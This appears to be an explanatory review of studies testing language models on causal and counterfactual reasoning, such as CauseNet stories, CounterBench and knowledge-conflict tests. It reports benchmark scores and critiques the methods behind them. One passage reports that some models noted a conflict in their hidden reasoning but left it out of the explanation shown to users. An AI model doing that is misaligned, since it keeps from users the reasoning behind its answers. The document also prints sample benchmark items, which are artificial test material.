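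The researchers repeated the test with real causal chains from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims from Wikipedia and other web pages. They told each chain once in sentences that GPT-4o wrote and once in the original sentences from the web. They counted a pair of events as a conflict if the model answered no when asked whether one typically affects the other, and yes when asked whether such an effect would be atypical. One such pair was streambank erosion and higher prices. They collected 100 stories with conflicts and 100 without.

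| Model and text | Conflict with memory? | Direct question | Chain of thought | Extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, generated text | No | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o, generated text | Yes | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o, real text | No | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| GPT-4o, real text | Yes | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, generated text | No | 88.4% | 83.7% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, generated text | Yes | 61.4% | 57.9% | 98.2% |
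| Llama 3.1 8B, real text | No | 81.6% | 79.2% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, real text | Yes | 48.8% | 49.9% | 93.2% |

GPT-4o scored 33 points lower on generated text and 39 points lower on real text when the premise conflicted with its prior knowledge. Chain of thought recovered only about 6 of those points on each, and it slightly lowered Llama's score on generated text.

The conflicts in this table are milder than the one in the stressful job example. From memory, GPT-4o would answer that erosion has no effect on prices, as it would for a fictive link, rather than that erosion lowers them. But the conflict questions are all about effects in the story, so the right answer is always yes and the answer from memory is always no. Treating two things as unrelated is therefore wrong every time, whereas in the CLadder tests with fictive links it could be right as often as wrong. This may be why the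 drop is so much larger here. Because the right answer is always yes, the score of 52.1% is also not a sign of guessing. It means that GPT-4o affirmed the story's effect about half the time and denied it the other half.

Some of the drop may come from longer causal chains. CauseNet's single links are claims that somebody published, and a model will recognise most of them. Surprising pairs like erosion and prices are more likely to be several links apart, and Yamin and colleagues don't describe matching the two groups of questions for chain length. If the conflict questions more often required joining three or four sentences, they would be harder even without a conflict.

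All these questions ask whether one event causes another, not what would have happened otherwise, so they test causal judgement in general. Counterfactual versions would be easy to write, because the researchers told the model that wrote the first set of stories to make clear that each effect would not have happened without its cause. They suggest such questions for future work.

The models in the table also date from 2024. In an extra test on the first set of stories, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort did much better than the older models when the links contradicted common knowledge.

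### Why the extracted graph does so much better

In the last column of the table, the model receives the story and a list of events in random order, and writes the events out as a causal chain. A program, rather than the model, then answers the question about each pair of events by following the arrows in the chain.

With this method, GPT-4o's accuracy on conflict questions in generated text rises from 67.2% to 98.7%. GPT-4o built the graph itself from the same story, so it must have been able to recover the stated links. Most of its wrong answers therefore come from its expectations about the particular pair it is judging, rather than from a failure to understand the text.

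Giving the model its own graph does not solve this. When Yamin and colleagues put both the story and the extracted order in the prompt and asked the question directly, the advantage largely disappeared. Even with the correct order in the prompt, GPT-4o could still give the answer that fit its prior knowledge.

The graph method gives the model some help that the direct question doesn't. Its instructions specify that all the events form a single chain, so the model only has to put them in order. In the conflict experiments, the stories also mention each cause before its effect, so listing the events as they appear is enough. This ordering can't fully explain the method's accuracy, because GPT-4o extracted graphs about as accurately from other stories that ran from effects to causes. Its direct answers about those stories were much worse, because it often took the event mentioned first to be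 the cause.

The rule that every event in a chain causes all later ones also leaves no room for doubt about whether an effect carries through. One CauseNet chain runs from higher prices to reduced demand to lower prices, so by this rule higher prices cause lower prices. Someone who answers no may still have fully understood the story.

The real text raises more doubts of this kind, because its sentences come from different sources. In one example, fatigue causes accidents in mines and factories, and "these accidents" are then the leading cause of injury for people aged 1 to 34. The second sentence must be about other accidents, since young children don't work in mines or factories. Graduate students who read samples of the stories rebuilt the intended chain at least 97% of the time, but nobody asked them the yes-or-no questions, so we don't know how often a careful person would reject an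 effect that the chain implies.

### Combining a false premise with stored knowledge

The stories contain everything needed for the answer, so a model could succeed by ignoring its own knowledge altogether. Everyday counterfactual questions are different, because they change one fact and leave the solver to supply the rest. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give the example of the country in which the Eiffel Tower would stand if Paris were in Italy. The solver has to:

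1. recall that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and keep that fact;
2. recall that Paris is in France, and replace that fact with the premise;
3. combine the two, which gives Italy.

A model that ignores the premise will answer France. One that simply repeats the place in the premise will answer Italy and be right by luck, so a fair test also needs premises that make no difference. If New York were in Canada, the Eiffel Tower would still be in France, and a model that repeats the premise would get this wrong. (Even the first item is open to debate. The tower was built for a French world's fair, so an Italian Paris might never have had one.)

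For their tests on existing models, the researchers used yes-or-no questions about causes. The prompt tells the model to assume that one thing causes another, then asks about a related effect. They compared four scenarios:

| The premise | Example premise | Example question | Accuracy without fine-tuning | GPT-4o after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes flooding. | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? | 90–100% | 90–100% |
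| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% | About 90% |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand. | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | Near 50% | Slightly higher |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, near 100% for GPT-5 | Higher than before |

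The second and third rows nearly provide a direct comparison between having no relevant knowledge and having knowledge that contradicts the premise. No model has a stored fact about rain and Timmy's diet, and accuracy there was 60% to 75%. Accuracy was lower, at about 50%, in the deserts example, where stored knowledge contradicts the premise. The comparison is imperfect because a model may also expect rain to have no effect on what children eat.

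GPT-5 was among the models that did poorly on contradictory premises, although it had done much better on contradictory stories. This could be because the model also has to draw on memory, using its knowledge of cacti while ignoring its knowledge of rain. But the questions may also be flawed. The intended reasoning is that rain expands deserts, deserts have cacti, and so rain promotes cacti. Yet even if rain expands deserts, too much water still rots cacti. In a causal graph, the premise adds an arrow from rain to deserts, but the expected answer also requires deleting the arrow from rain to dying cacti. The prompt without chain of thought even invites the model to "extrapolate beyond the given context", so a model that answers no may be using its knowledge as the prompt suggests.

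Like the stories, these items ask about general causes. They contain a false premise but no observed case, so a solver has no background factors to infer.

### What fine-tuning did

The last column of the table shows GPT-4o after fine-tuning on 160 counterfactual examples with written-out reasoning. Fine-tuning helped a lot when the premise added something new, but very little when it contradicted what the model knew. It also made Llama 3.1 8B less accurate when the premise was irrelevant.

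To find out why, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder trained small models from scratch on an invented network of entities and relations. The models learned the individual facts and could combine two of them to reach conclusions they had not seen in training. The researchers then fine-tuned them on questions with a false premise. The premise changed the first of the two facts in a third of the questions, changed the second in another third, and was irrelevant to the question in the rest.

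The models soon learned to repeat the entity named in the premise. That answer is always right when the premise changes the second fact, as in the Eiffel Tower example, so accuracy on those questions rose sharply, but it fell again with more training. The models had not learned to ignore irrelevant premises, and accuracy on questions containing them stayed low throughout.

General forgetting doesn't explain this, because a control group trained to write out its intermediate steps, without any false premises, soon reached 100%. Another group, trained from the start on counterfactual questions mixed with the ordinary facts, came close to 100% on all three kinds of question. So a network of this type can learn to override facts selectively, at least in a small artificial world, but has difficulty learning to do so after its initial training.

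The small models relied too much on the premise, whereas GPT-4o relied too much on stored facts. The researchers suspect that commercial models lean towards stored facts because their developers train them to be factual. That is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by comparing a model before and after such training.

### When only half the facts are false

Questions about documents, rather than causes, allow a cleaner comparison of missing and misleading memories. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, keeping the text consistent. Most of the questions could be answered from the text. The rest could not be answered from either version, and the model was supposed to decline them.

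Across nine models, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 5.3 points when everything was invented. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, dropped from 95.7% to 92.3%. In this condition, the models had no memorized facts to draw on because the people described don't exist.

The researchers also tried replacing only some of the names and numbers. A page on the moon landings might keep Neil Armstrong's name but change the year. Accuracy fell as the replaced share rose to about half, then partly recovered as the share approached 100%. Accuracy should have kept falling if unfamiliarity were the only problem, so the recovery suggests that a familiar name next to a false fact lowers accuracy more than a page of entirely unfamiliar names does.

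When models got questions about the fully invented pages wrong, they rarely gave the true answer from the original article (1.0% to 3.2% of errors on questions that required reasoning). Tighidet and colleagues conclude that direct recall is not the main cause of failure. However, a fully invented page contains nothing to trigger recall of the original fact. Counting the same errors on half-replaced pages, which still mention Armstrong and so could trigger recall of 1969, would be a better test of whether remembered facts replace the answer in the text.

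### Policies with surprising effects

In the examples so far, the prompt supplied the surprising fact. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tests models on surprising findings from real policies, which they have to recall or work out. One finding is that when Israeli daycare centres began to fine parents for late pickups, late pickups increased, because the fine turned an obligation into a service with a price.

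He chose 40 policy evaluations from economics and social science and sorted them by whether the published finding matched what an informed layperson would expect. He counted 13 as obvious, 6 as ambiguous and 21 as counter-intuitive. Four models answered each question ten times with each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 answers. For 26 cases, the model had to say whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly if the policy had not existed. These questions are counterfactual in form because they look back at a real event. The other 14 were yes-or-no questions.

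The overall accuracy of 79.6% is hard to interpret because the right answer to all 14 yes-or-no questions is no. The models got 98.7% of these right, but a model that tends to answer no would also score well on them. Thirteen of the 14 are counter-intuitive cases, which makes that category look easy. With these questions included, accuracy is about 87% for counter-intuitive cases, compared with 68% for obvious ones.

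On the 26 three-way questions, accuracy was nearly the same for obvious (68.2%), ambiguous (72.9%) and counter-intuitive (69%) cases. GPT-5.2 scored 94.5% on the counter-intuitive cases, about the same as its overall 94.3%. Of the four models, only GPT-4.1, the weakest, did worse on the counter-intuitive cases (43.2%) than on the three-way questions as a whole (51.7%).

A difference does appear when we look at the prompts separately. The right-hand column follows from He's published averages.

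| Prompt | Counter-intuitive (8 cases) | Obvious or ambiguous (18 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 70.0% | about 73% |
| Model plays an experienced econometrician | 64.7% | about 48% |
| Chain of thought | 83.8% | about 97% |
| Structured reasoning | 85.0% | about 98% |
| Some analysts say the policy had no effect | 41.6% | about 31% |

Chain of thought raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on obvious cases but by only 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones. In He's statistical model of all 40 cases, it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 17.3 on obvious cases and by about 4.8 on counter-intuitive ones. He calls this the chain-of-thought paradox and argues that the written reasoning starts from an intuition, which later steps correct only in part. Taking the majority of ten answers raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive cases only from 69% to 71.9%, so most errors recurred across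 samples.

The wording of the questions could instead explain much of this. To say what would have happened without a policy, a model has to reverse the policy's effect. California's tobacco programme reduced smoking, so the official answer is that smoking would have increased without it. A model that does not reverse the direction will answer "decrease", as will one that reads the question as asking about change over time, since smoking was falling anyway. When the right answer was "increase", 72% of wrong answers were "decrease". He attributes these errors to intuition, but five of the 12 questions of this type are obvious cases, for which intuition gives the right direction.

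On a surprising case, such a slip can cancel out a wrong belief. A model that thinks fines made parents more punctual should answer that lateness would have increased without them, which is wrong. If it also forgets to reverse the direction, it answers "decrease" and is marked correct. Let k be the probability that a model believes in the right effect and s the probability of a slip. Ignoring the "no change" option:

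Accuracy = k × (1 − s) + (1 − k) × s

If chain of thought removes all the slips, accuracy rises to k, the share of effects the models know. The gain is s × (2k − 1), where s is the slip rate. If the models know all the obvious effects, so that k is 1, and slip 26.7% of the time, their gain on obvious cases is 26.7 points, as observed. On counter-intuitive cases, accuracy with chain of thought puts k at about 0.84, so the same slip rate gives a gain of about 18 points. The actual gain was 13.8 points, so slips alone could explain about two-thirds of the difference between the two observed gains, which He attributes to intuition.

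The remaining difference depends on two of the eight counter-intuitive three-way questions. Accuracy was by far the lowest on these, at 39% for the daycare fines and 38% for the effect of laws that let people carry concealed guns. Without them, average accuracy on counter-intuitive cases would be about 79%, clearly above the 68% for obvious ones. The models do seem to have some persistent wrong beliefs, but eight cases are too few to show that they generally do worse on surprising findings.

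### Error or reasonable doubt?

Whether a model should hold on to its expectations depends on what the question asks. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier work for the view that a model should follow a document when asked to report what the document contains, but resist it when asked for the model's own knowledge.

The CauseNet questions are about what is true "according to the hypothetical narrative". Answering them from general knowledge is an error, because the story can claim that erosion raises prices however unlikely that is. The cactus questions are less clear, because the model is told to assume something but also needs outside knowledge to answer. He's questions are about the real world, where it can be reasonable to doubt a surprising result.

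Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose that half of all unsurprising hypotheses are true but only a tenth of surprising ones, that studies detect 80% of real effects, and that they report an effect in 5% of cases where there is none. (These numbers are only for illustration.) After a positive study, the probability that the hypothesis is true is:

Unsurprising: 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 94%

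Surprising: 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%

The same evidence justifies less confidence in the surprising claim. He acknowledges that researchers still debate some of his findings, including the one about concealed guns, and that later work may overturn some official answers. Three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine got only 63% to 65% of the 40 cases right.

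Sorting cases by how surprising they turned out to be also puts any sensible forecaster at a disadvantage. If policies have the expected effect 80% of the time, a forecaster with no further information does best by always predicting the expected effect, which gives 80% accuracy overall but 0% on the surprising cases.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *EconCausal*, gave 19 models the result of a real economic study and asked them to predict the result of a related study in another setting. The two results agreed in 291 of 415 pairs, so copying the first would score 70.1%. The models averaged 74.8% overall, but only 44.3% on the 124 pairs that disagreed. They scored 55.8% on those pairs without the first study in the prompt, so including it misled them there, but it raised their accuracy on the other pairs from 83.3% to 87.7%. Relying on a related study is reasonable, but models can do much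 better than copying, since the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 80.6% of the disagreeing pairs right. Three economists who answered a small sample got 47.2% of such questions right, compared with 36.3% for the commercial models.

A reasonable prior hardly excuses a wrong answer, however, if the model was trained on the study and could recall the result. He found no link between a study's citation count and how accurately models answer questions about it, and concludes that models have learned the findings but fail to use them. All his cases are well known, though, so citation counts may not separate the findings the models learned from those they didn't. Lee and colleagues also found no significant link in a much larger set of papers. Neither result shows whether a model learned a particular finding but failed to use it, or never learned it.

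A model could give the answer that follows from the text and add that it seems unlikely. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested models on prompts that each contained a document contradicting their stored knowledge, and only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict. GPT and Claude models kept to their stored knowledge most often, and models in general were less likely to accept openly counterfactual claims than plausible ones. Gemini and two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation shown to the user.

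## At which step does the answer go wrong?

A model can answer wrongly because it misread the causal links, changed the wrong fact or worked out the consequences incorrectly, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which. In *CounterBench*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for the faulty step in models' written reasoning and found that most errors came after the models had read the links correctly. Yang and colleagues scored four stages of the task separately and concluded that the main difficulty is identifying the variables, especially those the text leaves unstated. These diagnoses can both be right because the two tests give models very different information.

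### CounterBench: chains of made-up events

CounterBench has 1,200 yes-or-no questions about events with made-up names such as "Ziklo". Half the answers are yes. There are 240 questions for each number of events from 5 to 9, and each question belongs to one of five types.

| Type | Number | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 250 | Would Y occur without X? |
| Joint | 250 | Would Y occur if two events were changed at once? |
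| Nested | 250 | Suppose X had not occurred, and in that imagined world a later event had not occurred either. Would Y occur? |
| Conditional | 250 | Another event was observed. Would Y occur without X? |
| Backdoor | 200 | Would Y occur without X, when a cause of X also affects Y by another route? |

Here is a conditional question with seven events. It follows the published template, with names invented for illustration:

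> We know that ziklo and brell together cause tovin, tovin causes marn, marn causes dosk, dosk causes fley, and fley causes quib. We observed brell. Would quib occur if not ziklo instead of ziklo?

The solver can use the three steps from the first section:

1. **Abduction.** Brell occurred, and ziklo has no effect on it, so it also occurs in the imagined case.
2. **Action.** Remove ziklo.
3. **Prediction.** Tovin needs both ziklo and brell, so it does not occur. Without tovin there is no marn, without marn no dosk, without dosk no fley, and without fley no quib. The answer is no.

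This answer depends on two assumptions. One is that "together" means both causes are necessary. If either were enough, brell alone would set off the chain and the answer would be yes.

The other assumption is that nothing happens without a listed cause. The published templates don't state this, and everyday English doesn't imply it. For example, lightning causes forest fires, but a forest can burn without lightning. If each of the five events from tovin to quib had a 10% chance of occurring for some unlisted reason, and each still caused the next, quib would occur without ziklo 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). With the same 10% chance in a single chain of nine events, the last would occur without the first 57% of the time, so the better answer would be yes.

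### What a causal prompt changed

Chen and colleagues tested ten models, the newest from 2024, with a plain prompt and with the step-by-step causal prompt that CLadder's creators designed. The causal prompt tells the model to extract the causal graph, classify the question, collect the given facts and write the problem formally before solving it.

| Model | Plain prompt | Causal prompt | Change in points |
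|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 75.8% | +23.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9% | 74.2% | +22.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 71.0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 50.4% | 64.8% | +14.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.8% | 64.2% | +24.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4% | 59.8% | +9.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.6% | 59.0% | +7.4 |
| GPT-3 (Davinci-002) | 51.9% | 49.3% | −2.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.6% | 49.1% | −1.5 |
| GPT-3 (Babbage-002) | 49.6% | 9.8% | −39.8 |

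With the plain prompt, only Gemini 1.5 Flash did clearly better than chance. For four of the five question types, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Babbage each gave the same answer to every question of that type, which guarantees a score of exactly 50% on a balanced set. Those scores are weak evidence of how well the models can follow a causal chain, because the models may have answered without working through it.

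With the causal prompt, six of the ten models gained at least 7 points, and the standard error of a change is about 2 points. Chen and colleagues write that the prompt brought most models little or no improvement, which seems to understate their own results. The three oldest models did worse, and Babbage's score collapsed because most of its responses contained no clear yes or no.

CounterBench has no commonsense version, so its low scores alone don't show that the meaningless names cause the errors. The comparison between prompts suggests that the names are not the main problem, because GPT-4o's score rose 23 points when the prompt changed and the made-up words stayed the same. On CLadder's counterfactual questions, replacing familiar names with meaningless ones lowered GPT-4o's score by only 6 points. Putting ordinary words into the CounterBench templates would measure the effect of the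 names directly.

### Most errors come after the graph

To find out where the causal prompt still failed, Chen and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into three groups:

- **Wrong inference (86%).** The model identified the causal links correctly but then predicted the final event wrongly.
- **Wrong relations (12%).** The model got the causal graph or the given facts wrong.
- **Wrong conclusion (2%).** The model worked out the final event correctly but then gave an answer that contradicted it.

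If GPT-4o's errors were divided in the same way, it misread the links or facts in about 3% of all questions and made inference errors in about 21%. This is consistent with the earlier test, where supplying the true graph helped only some models.

Even a small error rate per link could produce a score like GPT-4o's. Suppose a model handles each link in a seven-event chain correctly 90% of the time and guesses the answer once it has made a mistake. It would handle all six links correctly 53% of the time (0.9⁶) and guess correctly in half of the remaining cases, for a total of about 77%.

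"Wrong inference" is a broad category, however. It would include a model that lost its place in the chain, one that took "together" to mean that either cause was enough, and one that allowed for unlisted causes. The last model would have reasoned sensibly about a question that was missing an assumption.

### CoIn: trace every event, then check

Chen and colleagues designed another prompt, CoIn (short for "counterfactual inference"), to reduce the inference errors. It takes the model through five phases:

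1. **Extraction.** Write each causal link as "event 1 → event 2" and list the known values, adding nothing that the text doesn't state.
2. **Abduction.** Infer the underlying conditions from the observed facts.
3. **Intervention.** Apply the change in the question.
4. **Forward inference.** Work through the consequences event by event. The model judges how promising each step is and can return to an earlier point.
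5. **Backtracking validation.** Check the whole chain for contradictions.

Gemini 1.5 Flash improved on every type of question:

| Type | Plain prompt | Causal prompt | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 75.2% | 72.4% | 98.4% |
| Joint | 67.2% | 72.4% | 90.0% |
| Nested | 76.0% | 78.4% | 94.0% |
| Conditional | 65.6% | 70.8% | 89.6% |
| Backdoor | 53.0% | 58.5% | 74.5% |
| All | 68.0% | 71.0% | 89.9% |

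CoIn removed about two-thirds of the errors that remained with the causal prompt. The names and questions were the same, so Gemini 1.5 Flash could handle most of these chains when prompted to go through them event by event. The gain is consistent with the diagnosis of faulty inference. However, CoIn changes several things at once, including how the model writes down the links, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the search or the final check.

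### Newer models score at chance

In October 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported that several leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, no better than guessing. GPT-5.5 scored 51.9% without reasoning and 50.3% with it. Yet with reasoning it had correctly answered 94.0% of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, which also require working out what follows from exact rules.

Clarke and colleagues take the gap as evidence that high CLadder scores come from patterns specific to CLadder and don't carry over to other tests. But a lack of causal skill doesn't explain the CounterBench scores well. Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, scored 68% with a plain prompt and almost 90% with CoIn, and GPT-5.5 is unlikely to be worse at following a chain of seven events.

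The newer models may instead have interpreted the questions differently. A model that allows for unmentioned causes can't tell whether the last event would occur, and if it then gives the same answer every time, it will score 50%. CLadder's questions avoid this problem by opening with a statement that there are no unmentioned causes.

Clarke and colleagues found evidence against this explanation. When they removed that opening statement, the causal graph or both from CLadder's questions, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points across five leading models. But most CLadder questions are about probabilities, and may depend less on the statement than questions about deterministic chains do. Adding the statement to CounterBench's questions and counting how often each model answers yes would show whether interpretation is the problem.

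CounterBench also has surface patterns. A random forest that used only superficial features of the text scored 79.1%, higher than GPT-4o with the causal prompt. A score in the 70s is therefore weak evidence of causal inference. CoIn's 89.9% is harder to explain this way because it is almost 11 points above the random forest's score.

### Four stages, scored separately

The events in CounterBench are all named in the question. Yang and colleagues also tested what happens when a model has to find the variables itself. They divided the task into four stages:

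1. **Finding the variables.** The model names the exposure (the thing that the question will change), the covariates (existing circumstances that may affect the rest), the mediator (the step through which the exposure acts) and the outcome.
2. **Building the graph.** The model draws the arrows between them.
3. **Identifying the change.** The model states the new value of the exposure.
4. **Predicting the outcome.** The model works out the new mediator and the new outcome.

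At each stage, the model received the correct results of the earlier stages, so a mistake in finding the variables could not lower its score for the graph.

The researchers tested seven models: GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL and two versions of Llama 4. The 11 datasets contain about 48,600 items. Three are plain text, three combine text with images, two involve mathematics and three involve code. Several of the tasks in these datasets are not counterfactual questions as defined in the first section. In one, the model has to change a sentence's word order, in another it has to do arithmetic in a different number base, and in a third it has to describe the bugs in a program.

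The table shows the seven models' average F1 scores (out of 100) on one dataset of each kind, calculated from the published results.

| Dataset | Exposure, stage 1 | Covariates, stage 1 | Mediator, stage 1 | Outcome, stage 1 | New mediator, stage 4 | New outcome, stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRASS (text) | 89.7 | 87.9 | 79.7 | 86.0 | 83.2 | 77.6 |
| Arithmetic (mathematics) | 80.8 | 78.9 | 73.7 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 69.0 |
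| COCO (images) | 69.7 | 67.6 | 61.7 | 68.0 | 63.9 | 56.8 |
| Open-Critic (code) | 65.1 | 63.0 | 58.4 | 64.2 | 60.5 | 54.0 |

The two middle stages were easier. F1 for the graph was mostly above 90, and the models usually identified the change correctly. Yang and colleagues therefore conclude that the models mainly struggle to find the variables, particularly in images and code, and to reason through mediators that the text doesn't mention.

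The mediator has the lowest score in the first stage on all four datasets, but in the last stage every model scored lower on the new outcome than on the new mediator, on all 11 datasets. This doesn't contradict the diagnosis, because the outcome depends on the mediator and a mistake in the mediator can carry over to the outcome. On CRASS, average F1 is already down to 83.2 for the new mediator and falls only another 5.6 points for the new outcome.

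### Is there one right mediator?

A low mediator score can also mean that the model chose a different but reasonable mediator. In one CRASS item, a woman opens a treasure chest, and the question is what would have happened if she hadn't. Yang and colleagues list the covariates as whether she has a key and whether she is strong enough, and the mediator as the release of the lock. The item mentions neither a key nor a lock. A model could reasonably name the lifting of the lid instead, and it can answer the question correctly without naming any mediator.

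Yang and colleagues' example of overthinking has the same problem. A person runs a marathon and collapses, and the expected mediator is dehydration. When prompted to explore several lines of reasoning, models answered "lack of training" or "overexertion" instead. Yang and colleagues object that the text doesn't directly support these answers, but it doesn't mention dehydration either. The mediator scores therefore partly measure whether a model fills a gap the same way the people who labelled the data did.

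In a separate experiment on code, the researchers varied how many steps back in the input the model had to look for the information that determines the mediator.

| Model | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 72.2% | 63.5% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4% | 26.1% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 58.3% | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.5% | 47.2% | 3.6% |

They attribute the decline to limited working memory. But accumulated errors alone would not produce such a sudden drop. If o4-mini succeeded at each step 72.2% of the time, it would get through three steps 38% of the time, not 9.7%. The three-step items may be harder in some other way, or their expected mediators may be harder to guess.

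### What the aids added

Yang and colleagues tried to help the model in two ways. They used specialised programs to pick out candidates for the causal variables (people and things in the text, objects in the images, or functions and variables in the code), and the model chose from these. For the unstated variables, they prompted the model to reason step by step, in some cases taking a majority vote over five attempts.

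The table shows the reported gain in F1 on the final outcome, as a range over four models and four datasets.

| Aid | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Programs that find the stated variables | 1.2–4.2 |
| Prompts for reasoning about the unstated variables | 3.3–11.2 |
| Both | 5.3–14.2 |

The larger gains from the prompts support the view that the unstated variables are the bigger obstacle. The exact figures are less reliable because they come from comparing runs through the whole process with scores on the fourth stage alone, where the models had received the correct variables and graph.

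Some of the published gains for the first stage are also impossible. Llama 4 Scout scored 88.5 for finding the exposure in CRASS, and the reported gain from the programs is 15.2 points, which would bring the score to 103.7 when the maximum is 100.

### Why the diagnoses differ

Chen and colleagues found that most errors on CounterBench occur when models apply the stated rules in order. Unstated mediators can't explain the errors, because the question names every event between the first and the last, and the choice of variables can't explain them either.

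In the last stage of the other study, the models also had the variables and the graph, but not the rules. An arrow from the lock to the chest shows that the lock affects the chest, but a model needs general knowledge to predict that a locked chest stays closed. A low score at that stage can come from missing knowledge, faulty inference or disagreement with the labels. General knowledge does not help on CounterBench, so a wrong answer there is better evidence of faulty inference, provided that the model interprets the rules as intended.

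In both studies, building the graph was the easier part, as it was for the models that extracted causal chains from stories. Everyday questions also require a model to find what the text leaves out. That may be why missing or unsupported links were the most common fault in weak WhatIfBench answers for each of the six models Wang and colleagues tested.

### Abduction remains largely untested

Neither study scores abduction separately, although that step separates a counterfactual from an intervention. Yang and colleagues illustrate their method with a student from a low-income family who has no tutor, studies 5 hours a week and scores 78 in an exam. Their formulas give 9 hours of study and a score of 85 for the same student with a tutor.

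The formulas use only the tutoring, the family's income and the new study time. They don't use her actual score of 78, so they give 85 for any student from a low-income family who has a tutor, which answers a rung 2 question. Suppose the rules had predicted 75 for her without a tutor. Her actual score was 3 points higher, and if whatever caused the difference stayed the same, she would also score 3 points above the predicted 85 with a tutor, which is 88.

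Most of the question templates in CounterBench don't require any inference from effects back to causes either. The backdoor template comes closest, because V1 is the only listed cause of X, so if X occurred, V1 must have occurred too. GPT-4o with the causal prompt also scored lowest on these questions, at 60.5% compared with 72% to 82% on the other types.

Abduction may not be the reason, because in the published backdoor example the next event needs both X and V1. Without X, that event doesn't occur whether or not V1 did, so a solver who skips abduction still gets the right answer. If V1 alone were enough to cause the next event, the final event would occur even without X, and only a solver who had inferred V1 from X could know that.

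## Do longer reasoning, code or training improve the answers?

A language model that answers a counterfactual question in one word has to infer the background factors, apply the hypothetical change and recompute the effects before it produces that word. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers for each word piece they produce, which limits how many steps they can do in sequence. A model that writes out its reasoning first can record an intermediate result, such as that a background factor must be active, and use it in later steps.

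Written reasoning greatly improved GPT-5.5's accuracy on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals. But it can build on a wrong first intuition, as He argues happens with policies that have surprising effects. Researchers have therefore also tried training models on the reasoning steps, checking their answers for consistency and having them write programs.

### Counterfactuals without written steps

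Miller and colleagues tested whether a network can do all three steps in a single prediction. They trained small transformers of the GPT-2 type from scratch on sequences of numbers. Each prompt contains pairs of x and y that follow the linear rule from the first section, Y = βX + U, where β stays the same within a prompt and U differs from pair to pair. The prompt then points to one pair, gives a new value x′, and asks what y would have been. The right answer is:

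y′ = y + β × (x′ − x)

The network never has to compute U separately, because y already contains it. But it does have to estimate β from the other pairs.

The transformer learned to do this almost as accurately as possible. Recurrent networks, an older design, also learned the task but needed more pairs in the prompt. A transformer without attention, the mechanism that looks up earlier parts of the input, did no better than always predicting the average. Spreading the same eight attention units over more layers reduced the error, which fits the idea that the steps must happen in sequence. More varied training data also helped.

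So a network can in principle learn counterfactual prediction, even without writing anything down. However, the researchers trained the networks for exactly this task, using numbers with no familiar meaning. They also assume that no hidden factor affects both x and y, and their mathematical argument covers only rules where x and y together determine U. The coffee rule from the first section, C = H or N, isn't one of these rules, because when someone lives near a college and drinks coffee, the hidden factor H may or may not be active.

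### What written steps add

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* compares Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters when they answer directly and when they write out their reasoning first. Each question describes ten abstract yes-or-no variables, gives all the probabilities and asks for another, and the answer must be within 0.01 of the correct value. Before any extra training, the models did better on all three rungs when they reasoned first, and larger models benefited more. On rungs 1 and 2, the largest model did better when it reasoned without extra training than when it was trained to answer directly.

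On rung 3, however, the researchers found no attempts to infer the background factors (abduction) in the written reasoning they read, and longer reasoning is of limited use without this step. Some answers treated the counterfactual as an intervention or an association. Adding hints to the prompt on how to solve such questions made little difference.

### A program with a hidden input

Many tests of counterfactual reasoning give the solver every relevant fact, so that abduction takes no work. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, avoid this by asking about short programs with a hidden input. This is one of their programs, slightly simplified:

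```
r = a hidden whole number from 2 to 8

if x > 15:
    if r < 5:
        result = x + r
    else:
        result = r * x
else:
    result = r - x
```

If someone ran it with x = 10 and got −4, what would the result have been with x = 20 and the same r?

1. **Abduction.** Because 10 is not above 15, the last line produced the result. So r − 10 = −4, and r must be 6.
2. **Action.** Set x to 20.
3. **Prediction.** Now x is above 15 and r is not below 5, so the result is 6 × 20 = 120.

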